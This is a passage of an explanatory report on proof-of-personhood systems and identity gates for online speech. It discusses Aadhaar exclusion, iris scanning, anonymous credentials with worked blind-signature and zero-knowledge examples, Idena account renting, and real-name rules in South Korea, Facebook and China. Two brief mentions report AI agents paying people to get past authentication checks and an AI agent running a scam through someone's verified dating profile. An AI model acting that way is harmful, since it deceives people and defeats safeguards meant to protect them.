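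The strongest evidence comes from Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India that distributes subsidised grain through local shops. From 2016, officials introduced fingerprint readers in the shops to stop "leakage", grain that the state pays for but households never receive, often because someone has diverted it.

For *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) worked with the state to randomly choose which sub-districts would introduce the readers first, in an area with about 15 million beneficiaries. They then surveyed households about the grain they had received and compared the answers with what the state had sent out.

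The fingerprint requirement alone did not reduce leakage. The average household received about as much as before, so worn fingerprints did it little measurable harm. But households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card lost about 10% of the value of their benefits.

In 2017, the state began using the readers' records to calculate how much grain each shop should have left, and reduced its next delivery by that amount. Leakage fell considerably, but households also received less grain because shopkeepers passed on part of the cut. Muralidharan and colleagues could not randomise this second reform and relied on a natural experiment, so its effects are a little less certain.

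In total, they estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. Corruption also fell, so officials who looked only at the money saved could reasonably have called the reforms a success.

Between 2016 and 2018, Jharkhand also cancelled ration cards that it believed belonged to "ghost beneficiaries", people who did not exist. The Wire reports that, according to the same three economists, close to 88% of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households. Like California with its unemployment claims, the state had mistakenly treated a failure to complete the identity check as a sign of fraud.

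People will usually try harder to keep their food ration than to post on a forum, so a website with a similar requirement might lose a larger share of its users, though with far less serious results. Like a ration program, a site that switches existing members to a biometric check has to match old accounts to new scans, and it may delete the accounts of real people whose records don't line up.

### People whom the scanners can't read

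Some people have no usable fingerprints, often because age or manual work has worn them down. Others were born without irises, have lost an eye, or can't hold their gaze steady enough for a camera. Forrester notes that eye disorders may make iris recognition less accurate.

Adding iris scans to fingerprints greatly reduced enrolment failures in India. Mohammed Murad, an executive at the equipment maker Iris ID, told Biometric Update that iris systems had cut the share of people who could not enrol to 0.14%, and that the expected rate for other biometrics was more than 35 times higher, which would be about 5%. Murad's company sold the equipment, so the comparison may favour iris scans. At a rate of 0.14%, 1.4 million people in a population of one billion would still be unable to enrol.

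Having only one readable eye makes duplicate searches less reliable. In results that NIST updated in May 2026, one iris algorithm searched a database of 500,000 people. With the threshold set so that 0.1% of people not in the database would falsely match someone, it missed 0.6% of enrolled people when it had both eyes and 11.3% when it had one. Its failure-to-enrol rate was zero, but the test used existing images, so it doesn't measure how many people never got a usable picture.

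An operator could loosen the match threshold for people with one eye, which would catch more duplicates but also wrongly refuse more of these people. It could instead accept that a few of them might get a second account. The second option seems clearly better for most forums, because there are too few people with one eye to support a large Sybil attack.

Aadhaar's formal exception process lets people enrol without fingerprints, irises or both. For later checks, an office can accept a one-time code sent to the person's registered phone, if they have one. These fallbacks help only if the shopkeeper knows about them and is willing to use them. Like a voting registrar, a shopkeeper who can choose whether to offer an exception has power over the person asking for it.

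World's fallback for people whose irises can't be scanned is less clear. Axios mentions that the project has sign-in options that don't use biometrics, and Biometric Update describes a demonstration in which the project's chief executive verified himself with a selfie from a hospital bed. But a selfie can't replace an iris scan in a search for duplicates among millions of people, so a site that wants one account per person may accept only verification by the Orb. Someone whose eyes the Orb can't read would then depend on the site offering another way in.

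The project's own foundation, World Foundation, lists "exclusion of users who cannot use a particular technology" among the risks of digital identity, along with inaccurate or biased biometrics, in *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), a comment to US financial regulators. It recommends that companies consider whether alternative methods are available when they choose an identity system, but does not ask regulators to require them.

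## Anonymous credentials that prove a person without naming them

A document check or an iris scan can limit each person to one account, but the company that runs it learns a lot about them. Anonymous credentials are meant to keep the limit without giving websites that information. One organisation verifies each person once, and afterwards they show websites only that they are a person. The cryptography can do this, which would stop sites from using the credential to track people. But some people won't be able to get a credential, and others will rent theirs out.

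### The personhood credential proposal

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes what such a system should do without choosing a particular design. An issuer, such as a government, company or charity, checks that someone is a person and gives them at most one credential. A state could, for example, give one to everybody with a tax number. The credential expires or needs renewing, so that a stolen or sold one does not work forever.

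The holder then uses a different pseudonym at each website. A forum can recognise a returning member and limit how many accounts each credential can open. If it bans someone, that person can't rejoin with the same credential, even though the forum never learns their name. Nobody can use the credential to link these pseudonyms to each other, even if the websites and the issuer pool their records, a property cryptographers call unlinkability.

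Adler and colleagues deliberately accept that someone who enrols with four issuers can have four credentials. A single issuer would limit credentials most strictly, but people would have nowhere else to go if it refused them or abused its position. Having four issuers gives people some choice, and four credentials are still little use to anyone who wants a thousand accounts.

The proposal relies on its authors' view that AI could not pass for a person offline or break advanced cryptography. An issuer could use the first limit by asking people to appear in person, or to show a passport that required them to do so.

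Three of the proposal's authors worked at OpenAI, whose head co-founded World. However, the proposal doesn't favour iris scans, and a credential need not involve biometrics.

### What the proposal says about access

Adler and colleagues list equitable access first among four concerns that need careful management. They expect frequent checks to frustrate people who are less comfortable with technology, including older people, whom scammers often target with AI. If websites admit only credential holders, whole groups could lose access. Refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential, and credentials based on government documents would reach some countries long before others.

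A credential also has to keep working when its holder moves abroad or gains a new citizenship, and anyone who loses it needs a way to recover it. Adler and colleagues add that the fear of losing access can be a burden even where a good recovery process exists.

They also argue that credentials could improve access. Billions of people have no official digital identity, and an issuer other than the state might be easier for them to use. Without credentials, people and companies may become unable to tell strangers from AI and start to distrust all strangers, which would probably hurt some groups more than others.

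Their main suggestion is to make credentials optional and use them to unlock extra features, so that people can still use the basic service without one. This would help, but the benefit may not last. Adler and colleagues warn that readers might discount posts by unverified people or even label them disinformation. Writing about AI agents, they explain that voluntary checks can become hard to avoid, because once everyone with a good record has chosen to verify, people treat a failure to verify as a bad sign. The same could happen to people, and readers would then be unable to tell a refugee who can't get a credential from a spammer who doesn't want one.

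### One person visits two sites

Suppose Amina wants to read a gardening forum and a debt-advice forum without anyone connecting her visits. She has already convinced an issuer that she is a person. She can prove this to the forums in two main ways.

One method is the blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum devised for digital payments in the early 1980s. The issuer signs a token without seeing it. In an example with small numbers, using a system called RSA, the issuer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. Every calculation keeps only the remainder after dividing by 33.

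1. Amina's browser picks a random token, 5, and a random number to hide it with, 2. It calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7, and sends 7 to the issuer.
2. The issuer signs by raising 7 to its secret power. 7⁷ leaves 28, which it sends back.
3. The browser divides 28 by 2. The result, 14, is the issuer's signature on the token 5.
4. At the gardening forum, the browser shows 5 and 14. The forum calculates 14³, which leaves 5, so it knows that the issuer signed this token.

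The issuer saw 7 and 28, and the forum saw 5 and 14. They can't match these up even if they share their records, because the issuer would have seen the same 7 and 28 if the browser had picked the token 32 and hidden it with 5. For the debt forum, the browser uses another token that it obtained in the same way.

Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, because anyone can split 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the secret. They also scramble the token before hiding it.

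A blind token shows that its holder passed the issuer's check, but it doesn't let a forum recognise Amina next month. For that, she needs a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Her phone holds a secret number *x*, tied to her credential. Each forum has a public number, say *g* for gardening and *h* for debt. Her pseudonyms are *gˣ* and *hˣ*, again keeping only remainders. Each pseudonym stays the same whenever she returns, and with large enough numbers nobody should be able to work back to *x* and link the two.

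To show that *gˣ* is hers, her phone does the following:

1. It picks a random number *r* and sends *t* = *gʳ*.
2. The forum replies with a random challenge, *c*.
3. The phone sends *s* = *r* + *cx*.
4. The forum checks that *gˢ* = *t* × (*gˣ*)ᶜ.

Both sides of the last line equal *g* to the power *r* + *cx*, so anyone who knows *x* can pass the check. An impostor could prepare an answer to one challenge but would have to guess which challenge was coming. The forum learns nothing about *x* because *r* hides it. A longer proof of the same kind shows that *x* belongs to a credential the issuer signed, without revealing the credential.

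### The Clear Human Web

Porcelli uses blind tokens in his design for a part of the web that admits only browsers a person vouches for. He builds it on the European Union's digital identity wallet, a free app that every member state must offer by December 2026. The wallet holds an official credential called person identification data (PID), which must be unique within the country that issues it.

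Websites could in theory ask the wallet directly. But each would have to register under EU rules, and two sites that saw the same PID could tell that they had the same visitor. Porcelli therefore puts a single registered issuer between the wallet and the sites:

1. For a refill, Amina's browser contacts the issuer once per "epoch", a fixed period such as a month. The issuer asks her wallet for proof that she holds a PID, but not for her name or age. The wallet also supplies a pseudonym for her to use with this issuer, which keeps count of her refills under it.
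2. The issuer blind-signs a fixed number of tokens, her quota, and her browser stores them. They expire at the end of the epoch, when the issuer changes its signing key.
3. For a visit, the site names the issuers it trusts and her browser hands over one token. The site checks the signature without contacting the issuer, rejects any token it has already seen, and lets her read until the session ends.

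People who publish sites need a PID too. The issuer blind-signs the site's address, and browsers can then show readers that a person publishes the site. Sites can let search engines and other declared crawlers in through a separate entrance.

Porcelli says the website side could work now, but the rest depends on the new wallets and on registration rules that apply from December 24, 2026. So far there is only his analysis, with no results from real users.

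### How many visitors can one person be?

Porcelli gives a limit for one person on one site in one epoch:

*N* ≤ *k*₁ + *k*₂ + …

*N* is the number of separate visitors the person can appear to be, and each *k* is the quota of an issuer the site accepts. Suppose the site accepts two issuers with quotas of 3 and 2.

| Person | Tokens from the first issuer | Tokens from the second | Most visitors they can be |
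|---|---|---|---|
| Enrols with both | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Enrols with the first only | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Enrols with both under four pseudonyms | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Has no wallet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The person in the third row exceeds the limit of five. The limit holds only if the issuers are honest and each person uses one pseudonym with each issuer. Current plans for the wallet don't enforce the use of one pseudonym per issuer, because they let people create several pseudonyms and delete old ones.

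The formula also sets only an upper limit, which protects a site from too many visits by one person. It doesn't guarantee anyone even one visit, so the person in the last row satisfies it despite being unable to get in.

Small quotas would be impractical in the current version. Amina's browser can use each token only once to protect her privacy, so quotas of 3 and 2 would give her five visits across the whole web until the next refill. Porcelli expects issuers to set quotas well above what people need for reading. If an issuer gave out 300 tokens a month, enough for about ten sites a day, someone could save them up and appear as 300 people in a single poll.

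Each stored token works once at every site that accepts its issuer, so a dishonest site could also take the tokens its visitors hand over and use them elsewhere. A site with 100,000 visitors could pose as 100,000 people on another. Browsers can avoid this by requesting tokens tied to one site, but they then need a new wallet check on the first visit to each site, and the issuer learns when that visit took place.

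Porcelli would eventually replace the tokens with zero-knowledge proofs and a pseudonym for each site, which would bring the limit down to one. He says that comments, edits and votes need this version because a site must be able to recognise a participant and refuse them later. Today's wallets can't do this, so his current design is mainly useful for controlling who can read a site, and a public consultation could not rely on it to count people.

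### Who can't get in, and who can be cut off

Porcelli concedes that his design excludes anyone without a PID in a wallet, including residents of countries outside the EU and people without a personal device that can run the wallet. A student in Lagos could not open or publish a gated site, whatever documents she had. Someone in Lyon who relies on a library computer would have the same problem.

The state that issues a PID can also revoke it. After that, the holder can use any unspent tokens until the epoch ends but can't get more. With monthly epochs, a person could lose access to every gated site within a month, including sites where they had done nothing wrong. Porcelli acknowledges that no website has this power today and that the state would still have it in the zero-knowledge version.

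A state that runs an issuer, or obtains its records, could also see who has tokens and how often they get more, but not which sites they read. Sites would learn which issuer signed each token, which would reveal the visitor's country if issuers are national.

Some of these exclusions result from using the EU wallet, and a site could accept other issuers with different requirements. But an issuer that checks people less carefully would approve more fake identities, so sites have a reason to accept only the strictest issuers.

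### Idena and its rented people

A person can also pass the check honestly and then let someone else use the result. Idena, a blockchain project launched in August 2019, provides the best evidence of how this happens. It aimed to give each verified person one account, one vote and an equal reward. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman traced its history up to May 2022 in *Compressed to 0*. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and he and Berman own its tokens, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failure.

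Idena used a test instead of documents or biometrics. All its members took the test at the same moment, every one to three weeks, since one person can't easily take two tests at once. They had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle showed photos in two orders, only one of which told a sensible story. Bots did not manage to create fake accounts during the study period, although current AI models might well do better. A few quick people could keep two or three accounts.

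Members earned tokens worth a median of $14 per round for about 15 minutes of work. Operators recruited people to take the tests and kept the secret keys to their accounts. One operator in Russia said he had found more than 500 people, and one in Indonesia had over 1,400 paid accounts. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate median hourly wages of $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia. An operator who paid someone the Indonesian median for 15 minutes would have spent 18 cents and kept $13.82.

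Idena tried to prevent people from selling their accounts by locking up a fifth of each member's earnings. The original owner could withdraw this money after a sale, and the withdrawal destroyed the account. Buyers also needed someone to pass the next test. Operators got around both obstacles by paying the same people to keep coming back.

In March 2021, Idena let accounts join openly declared pools, partly to make these arrangements visible. This also made pools cheaper to run, because an operator now needed one computer connection for the whole pool instead of one per account. Independent accounts fell from 62% of the network in June 2021 to 27% in May 2022.

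Ohlhaver and colleagues then examined all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. In every pool, accounts that supposedly belonged to different people made transactions at the same moment or one after another, and their money went to the operator. Payments between pools showed that some had the same operator, leaving 23 separate entities. By May 2022 these entities controlled at least about 40% of all accounts and distributed about 48% of the rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of accounts.

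This is good evidence that a few operators held other people's keys, but weaker evidence that they exploited everyone involved. Some operators said they were providing a service by running the software and exchanging tokens for local currency, and a few people who learned how Idena worked chose to return. However, an Egyptian operator shared an image of children taking part, and the researchers could not tell whether the children were paid or thought it was a game.

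One safeguard that did work made accounts in a declared pool give up their separate votes, so large pools had about 61% of accounts but only 2.4% of the votes. A website could copy this rule only if the people renting accounts admitted to it.

### Why poverty makes a pass worth selling

Idena paid people for being verified. Most websites would not, but people could still sell the use of their credentials to spammers who need them to open accounts. If someone offered $5 to use a person's credential on one forum, that would be about 87% of a day's median income in Indonesia and 29% in Russia, by the figures that Ohlhaver and colleagues used. A person who never planned to use the forum would give up almost nothing by accepting, so accepting may be a sensible choice.

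People who sell spammers the use of their credentials may later lose access themselves. Under the proposal by Adler and colleagues, a forum that catches the spammer can suspend the credential, and the issuer won't give the seller a second one. The spammer can find another seller, but the original seller can't get back into the forum. Many of the people shut out this way would be those who sold access because they were poor.

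With a quota of one, each person can supply a buyer with only one account per site, which makes large attacks much harder. The broadband industry's net neutrality campaign would have needed 8.5 million willing people for its 8.5 million fake comments. Paying them $5 each would have cost $42.5 million, about ten times what the campaign spent. Paying them 18 cents each would have cost only about $1.5 million, but finding that many people would still have been a huge task.

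A quota of one per person does little to stop a buyer who needs only 200 accounts to swing a small poll. Porcelli admits that his design can't distinguish a rented token from one that a person has lent to their own software. He also cites research on a marketplace where AI agents offer people a median of $25 for tasks, including getting past authentication checks.

A regulator could keep the price of renting a credential high by accepting only credentials from its own country, which is reasonable for a national consultation. An international forum that accepted only issuers in rich countries would also raise that price, but it would exclude honest people in poor countries.

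Cryptographers have proposed ways to discourage people from renting credentials. In one, a buyer who gets the seller's help to use a token can also steal the seller's secret. This might deter renting, but it punishes the seller, who is usually the poorer of the two.

### How users see these credentials

In *Personhood Credentials*, Ide and Sharma (2025) interviewed 23 people, mostly in the United States and Europe, about how they would want to get and use a credential. They showed participants a short video about the idea and discussed six uses, from banking to social media.

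Participants trusted governments most as issuers, followed by non-profits. Most also preferred to enrol with a government ID, except for social media and AI chatbots, where some accepted private companies as issuers. One participant did not want a government credential for social media because it would add "another layer of surveillance".

Many participants worried about risks they could not judge. One who had heard of World's iris scan said she would rather stay with email because she knew what information it kept. Another, in his late forties or early fifties, said he could not tell whether he was doing a scan correctly. Others feared that a few issuers would gain too much power. A strong proof of unlinkability may do little for people who can't check it and have no particular reason to trust whoever tells them about it.

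Participants saw benefits too. One woman earned much of her income from online studies and suspected that bots were taking paid places she could have had, so she thought a check that participants were human might make things fairer.

Several participants worried about people sharing or selling credentials and suggested regular face or fingerprint checks. One pointed out that friends or relatives who help someone set up a credential might keep access to it. Regular checks could catch this, but they would also bring back the problems of biometric gates.

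These interviews can't show how common any of these views are. Of the participants, 87% had a bachelor's degree, 65% had a background in technology, and all already used services that verified them. Ide and Sharma therefore heard very little from the people most likely to have trouble getting a credential.

### Can AI break the cryptography?

In 2024, Adler and colleagues wrote that AI systems "cannot bypass state-of-the-art cryptographic systems". They reasoned that neither people nor AI had a known efficient way to solve certain mathematical problems.

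On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that tests of their unreleased AI models had led each company, independently, to discover that some cryptography now in use online is weaker than people had thought. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so a software patch can't simply remove them. The companies did not say which cryptographic methods were affected or publish the methods they used to find the weaknesses. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer methods that should also withstand quantum computers. Two days earlier, NIST (2026) had said it remained confident in those standards and urged organisations to switch to them faster.

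Outsiders have tried to work out what is affected. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptographer Valsorda (2026) inferred from the wording of a December 2 US government warning that common 256-bit elliptic curves, a type of mathematics behind many digital signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He thinks RSA might be fine for now. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who advised replacing both RSA and elliptic curves. Prince had received a briefing but could not give details.

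Nobody has reported a forged personhood credential. But it is no longer safe to rely on the general claim that AI can't break advanced cryptography. The narrower claim that still holds is that nobody has publicly reported AI breaking the post-quantum standards.

If someone broke RSA, they could forge unlimited blind tokens and fill a site with bots. They still could not trace Amina's old visits, even with unlimited computing power, because every token is equally consistent with what the issuer saw. Her pseudonyms *gˣ* and *hˣ* are more exposed. Systems of this kind usually run on elliptic curves, and anyone who could work out *x* from the pseudonyms could link her gardening and debt accounts, even from records the forums saved years ago. Some designs create pseudonyms in ways that avoid this weakness.

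Porcelli's design uses RSA for its tokens, but the issuer first has to check the signature on the wallet's PID. If that signature relied on an elliptic curve that had been broken, a forger could forge PIDs for invented people and get genuine tokens for them.

Designers can't swap in the standard post-quantum signature, ML-DSA, because it is not a blind signature. Once replacements exist, issuers will have to renew credentials and users will have to update their phones. People whose phones no longer receive updates could then lose access, even if they had enrolled without trouble.

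### Tracking and the problems that remain

An anonymous credential protects privacy much better than uploading an ID to every site. A hacked forum would have no passport photos to leak, and two forums could not use the credential to discover that they share a member. But sites can still track people in other ways. Porcelli notes that a visitor's network address can link their visits unless they use Tor, and Adler and colleagues make the same point about browser details.

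An anonymous credential doesn't help someone who has no accepted document or suitable phone, because the cryptography begins only after enrolment. It also doesn't show whether an enrolled person is acting freely or renting out their credential, or whether they write their own posts. Adler and colleagues give the example of someone who handed a verified dating profile to an AI agent to run a scam. Limiting each person to one profile would keep the scam small but wouldn't stop the AI agent from talking to other users.

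A dating site that wanted to stop this would have to look for signs of AI, such as activity at all hours. That would flag some AI agents, but also people who work nights or can't sleep. A forum that objects to AI-written posts would still need moderators or an AI-text detector, with the same risk of wrongly accusing people who write in a second language.

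## What issuers, platforms and states can do with control of a gate

Whoever controls a gate can use it for purposes other than stopping bots, such as excluding or identifying critics. An issuer can refuse someone a credential even if the credential would perfectly hide that person's name. Most of the documented harm comes from systems that tied accounts to legal names. Few sites use anonymous personhood credentials, so warnings about their abuse are still mainly predictions.

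### Four powers over who can speak

Controlling a gate involves four powers, which different organisations may hold. The table compares a private system such as World's, a state system such as China's, and a mixed one in which companies or websites rely on state documents.

| Power | Private system | State system | Mixed system | Possible limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing enrolment | The company | The agency that issues identities | The state, by withholding documents, or the company that checks them | Another issuer, a court |
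| Revoking a credential | The company | The agency | The state or the company | Notice, appeals, another issuer |
| Choosing which issuers or users count | The company and each website | The government, if it makes one credential compulsory | Each website, within the law | Rival websites, laws that require alternatives |
| Learning who spoke | Anyone with records linking people to accounts | The agency and the police | Whoever keeps the records, and police who demand them | Collecting less data, unlinkability |

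Choosing who counts is the least obvious of these powers. Websites choose which issuers to accept, and an issuer may choose which websites can check its credentials. In India, for example, private companies need government approval to identify people through Aadhaar. Adler and colleagues warn that a dishonest issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist and use them to swing a poll, although they give no example of this happening.

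Adler and colleagues worry that personhood credentials could concentrate power in a few issuers and large websites. They consider the danger greatest when the issuer is not an elected government with checks on its power, or when influential websites face little regulation. Such issuers and websites may put their own interests ahead of users', and some issuers have financial ties to a cryptocurrency.

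Changing how people prove they are human moves this power but doesn't remove it. DiResta points out that each method creates its own chokepoint. A system in which members vouch for one another needs no documents or scans, but it may exclude newcomers, dissidents and isolated people.

### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea provides the best evidence of what happens when a democracy makes people identify themselves before they can comment. Its rule took effect in July 2007, after anonymous posters had exposed and viciously attacked several people. It first covered the largest portals and news sites. In 2009 the government extended it to any site with at least 100,000 daily users, which raised the number of covered sites from 37 to 153, according to the Constitutional Court of Korea's 2012 decision.

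People could still post under a pseudonym, but the website had to verify their identity first. Most sites paid a credit bureau to check each person's name against a state-issued resident registration number or another record. They then had to keep the verification data until six months after the post came down, which might mean keeping it indefinitely if the post stayed up.

In this system, the state issued the numbers, credit bureaus checked them, and websites held records that the police could request. Foreigners and overseas Koreans without a number could not use the most common check to post. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2012* reports that the system made it hard for foreign residents to use many online services.

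Google refused to comply. It turned off uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube, but users got around this by changing their country setting, according to Caragliano's *Real Names and Responsible Speech*. The regulator did not punish Google, while Korean companies complained about having to pay for verification.

### What happened to abuse and participation

In *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, Cho and Kim compared posts on two political forums from the 60 days before and after the rule took effect. One forum showed pseudonyms, and the other had always shown real names. They also looked at the same period in 2006 to see what might have happened without the rule.

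| Share of posts with swear words | First 60 days | Next 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymous forum, 2007 | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Pseudonymous forum, 2006 | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Real-name forum, 2007 | 4.66% | 4.71% |
| Real-name forum, 2006 | 6.88% | 5.17% |

The share fell by more than a quarter on the pseudonymous forum, which suggests the rule had some effect there. But this is only one forum, and most large Korean sites had already checked identities at sign-up, so many users faced no new check in 2007. Publicity about the law may have reminded them that the authorities could trace them.

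Other studies were less encouraging. Woo, Nah and Choi (2010), in *An empirical analysis of the effect of the real-name system*, found less slander and swearing in replies but no reduction in original posts. Cho and Kwon (2015), in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, found that compulsory verification increased inflammatory comments on political news, whereas voluntary identification reduced them. The regulator's own study found that malicious comments fell by 0.9%, according to Poynter (2012).

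The evidence on participation is also mixed. Cho and Kim found that daily posts on the pseudonymous forum fell from 462 to 388 in the first three weeks, while the number of people posting changed little. Over six months, posts rose sharply, which they attributed to political events. They concluded that the rule had no lasting effect on overall participation.

However, their figures suggest that some people left. Of those who posted on the pseudonymous forum in the month before the rule, 31% posted again in the month after, compared with 37% a year earlier. On the real-name forum, this share rose from 43% to 54%. Woo and colleagues found fewer posts and replies, fewer internet addresses used for posting, and more deleted posts. Cho and Kim note that the earlier study covered only ten days on each side of the change, so it can't show whether people came back.

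### The 2011 breach and the court's decision

In July 2011, hackers broke into SK Communications, which ran the social network Cyworld and the portal Nate. They appear to have taken the details of more than 35 million users, in a country of about 49 million people. The stolen data included names, phone numbers and email addresses, as well as encrypted passwords and registration numbers, according to Yoon (2024).

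Inside Privacy's *South Korea plans to end requirements for internet users to use* argues that the real-name law made the breach worse. This is plausible because the law obliged many sites to keep identity data, but the law was probably not the only cause. Large sites had collected registration numbers before it existed, and the regulator did not apply it to social networks. The following month, the government said it would go ahead with plans to scrap the system (Index on Censorship's *South Korea plans to scrap real name system* (2011)).

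The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule in August 2012. It accepted that reducing abuse was a legitimate aim and rejected the claim that the rule was prior censorship, because the rule applied regardless of what a post contained. But it found that the authorities had less intrusive options. Police could often trace offenders through internet addresses, and victims could have posts removed or seek compensation. Someone determined to hide could avoid being traced by using another person's computer, but they could also get around the rule by using another person's registration number.

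The Court also said the rule "treats citizens as if they are all potential wrongdoers", and it weighed the rule's harms against its benefits. The regulator's research showed no significant fall in defamatory or insulting posts, and some users had moved to foreign sites. The stored data could leak, and honest people might stay silent because they weren't sure which posts were illegal.

South Korea kept some identity checks. In 2021 the Constitutional Court struck down a separate rule for news sites during election campaigns (*Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021)). But it later voted five to four to uphold checks on message boards run by public institutions (Choi, *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*). People who can't use these boards may have no other place to be heard.

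### Facebook's name policy

No law required Facebook to demand real names. It argued that fake accounts threatened the integrity of its network. It also had a commercial reason, since real identities make targeted advertising more valuable. Its policy went further than South Korea's rule in requiring users to show their names to other people.

In 2014, Facebook locked out many drag performers who used their stage names. Its product chief, Chris Cox, apologised and explained that one person had reported several hundred of the accounts as fake. Facebook also suspended Native American users whose real names it mistook for fake ones, including Dana Lone Hill, a Lakota woman. In late 2015, it began asking people who reported a name for more information and letting users explain special circumstances.

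Facebook's documented wrongful refusals didn't require any ill will from the company. It relied on other users to report suspicious names, which gave anyone with a grudge a way to cut someone off. Its idea of a normal name also worked against people whose names were unfamiliar to the company. A performer known only by a stage name might have had to choose between losing an audience and revealing a legal name to Facebook.

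The policy also affected political organising. On election day in November 2010, Facebook removed "We are all Khaled Said", an Egyptian page named after a man killed by police, because its administrator used a pseudonym. The page had more than 400,000 followers and was encouraging them to document election fraud. Facebook restored it after someone in the United States agreed to act as administrator. Caragliano adds that hostile governments used the policy against activists by reporting their accounts.

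### China's network identity scheme

China already required people to register their real identities before posting, so its new scheme mainly changes who checks and holds that information. Since July 15, 2025, people have been able to get an internet code and certificate from a national service. The code is a string of letters and digits that doesn't openly reveal who someone is (Wang (2025), in *New measure to ensure online safety*). To enrol in the pilot app, people needed a national identity card and face recognition, according to the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 (2025).

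An official told China Daily that the main goal of China's cyberspace ID scheme was to protect personal information. When someone uses the service, a website should not ask for further identity details in plain text, according to Biometric Update's *China approves cyberspace IDs as part of federated identity scheme*. As the South Korean breach shows, this is a benefit, because hundreds of websites no longer need their own copies of a person's details.

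The service is free and officially voluntary. By July 2026, 40 million people had enrolled and more than 530 apps and websites were using it, according to police figures published by Hangzhou Net (2026). Enrolled users are a small share of China's internet users. But avoiding the service may become harder, because 25 laws, regulations or policy documents now mention it and some encourage organisations to use it first.

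The scheme reduces what websites learn but gives the state a central role in proving who people are. *China Introduces National Cyber ID Amid Privacy Concerns* (Chinese Human Rights Defenders, 2025) quotes a critic who warned that the authorities could "effectively erase your entire online existence" by revoking your certificate. Under the older system, a person banned from one platform might still use others. The warning is a prediction about how the authorities could use this power, and it would matter less if people could still log in to most sites without the certificate.

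In November 2026, eleven Chinese government and party bodies issued rules for a "distributed digital identity" that works across platforms. It uses a blockchain, a record shared among many computers, and is meant to let people manage their own identity information. Registration is again voluntary. But the police check citizens' identities before the system issues a digital one, and participating organisations must use services authorised by the Cyberspace Administration of China (2026). The state therefore still controls who gets a digital identity, even though the record is shared.

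Chinese Human Rights Defenders (2026) said the new rules would tighten state control over personal data and probably erode what remains of online anonymity. The rules' effects are still unknown, but the group reports that the authorities already use digital systems to restrict speech and monitor human rights defenders.

### When a ban follows the person

Today, someone banned from a forum can often return with a new email address and a different internet connection. This makes life miserable for moderators and for the targets of persistent abusers. A limit of one account per person would let a forum ban the person behind the account, and Adler and colleagues expect this to discourage abuse such as impersonation.

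The same loophole currently lets people whom a forum bans by mistake start again without winning an appeal. With a personhood credential, they might have no second chance. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that stricter enforcement could hurt people who break a rule by accident, and say users need to be able to find and understand the rules beforehand.

Small error rates also add up when bans are permanent. Suppose a forum wrongly bans 0.5% of its honest users each year and never reverses a mistake. If every ban lasts one year, about 0.5% of honest users are locked out at any time. If bans are permanent, about 5% will have lost access after ten years. In a group that moderators wrongly ban four times as often, about 18% will have.

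How far a ban reaches depends on who imposes it. With unlinkable pseudonyms, a poetry forum can't tell a debt-advice forum whom it has banned. But if the issuer revokes a person's credential, that person may lose access to every site that relies on it. A shared list of bad behaviour could have a similar effect.

In *Is "acceptably non-dystopian" self-sovereign identity even possible?*, White (2022) criticises a proposal for digital tokens that people could not remove from their records, including tokens for criminal convictions. Checking a criminal record now takes time and money, so few organisations do it. White predicts that if checks became quick and cheap, people might also need a clean record to join clubs, attend events or play online games. The same could happen with forum bans.

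### When verification is voluntary

Optional verification can still harm people who don't verify, because it changes what readers infer about them. Suppose a forum has 1,000 people and 1,000 bots, all posting equally often. Without verification, a random post has a 50% chance of coming from a person. Now suppose 80% of the people verify, and 5% of the bots also pass the check. The unverified accounts belong to 200 people and 950 bots, so the chance that an unverified post comes from a person falls to 17%. If 95% of the people verify, it falls to 5%.

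Once others have credentials, readers have a good reason to ignore people without them, even though those people have done nothing differently. Some may lack the right document, and others may distrust the issuer. Adler and colleagues suggest that a hostile government could exploit this by withholding credentials from dissidents, for example by blocking the hardware needed to enrol.

Credentials could also help dissidents. An activist who can prove she is a person without giving her name may be more believable than she is now. Whether dissidents gain or lose therefore depends heavily on whether they can get a credential.

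A platform can also use its software to give less prominence to people who haven't passed the gate, as X already does by ranking paying users' replies higher. The evidence that readers themselves will distrust people without personhood credentials is still mostly theoretical.

### The case for anonymous speech

In the classic American case, *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court overturned a fine against Margaret McIntyre, who had handed out leaflets against a proposed school tax, some without her name. In a passage that Adler and colleagues quote, the Court called anonymous pamphleteering "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent". People may have good reasons to hide their names, such as fear of losing a job, and anonymity can lead readers to judge an argument on its merits. In dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia argued that anonymity makes wrongdoing easier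 by removing accountability.

*McIntyre* restrains only governments. It also concerned a name printed on a leaflet, whereas many online gates identify a person only to a company. South Korea's regulator argued that its rule preserved anonymity because the public never saw the names. The Constitutional Court disagreed, because a pseudonym does not reassure people who fear the authorities if the authorities can look up who is using it.

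That fear had some basis. Park Dae-sung, who wrote about the economy on a Korean forum as "Minerva", predicted the collapse of Lehman Brothers and a crash in the Korean currency. Police arrested him and prosecutors accused him of harming the financial markets, but a court acquitted him in April 2009. It is unclear whether records kept under the real-name rule helped to identify him, but the case showed other users that a pseudonymous critic could be arrested.

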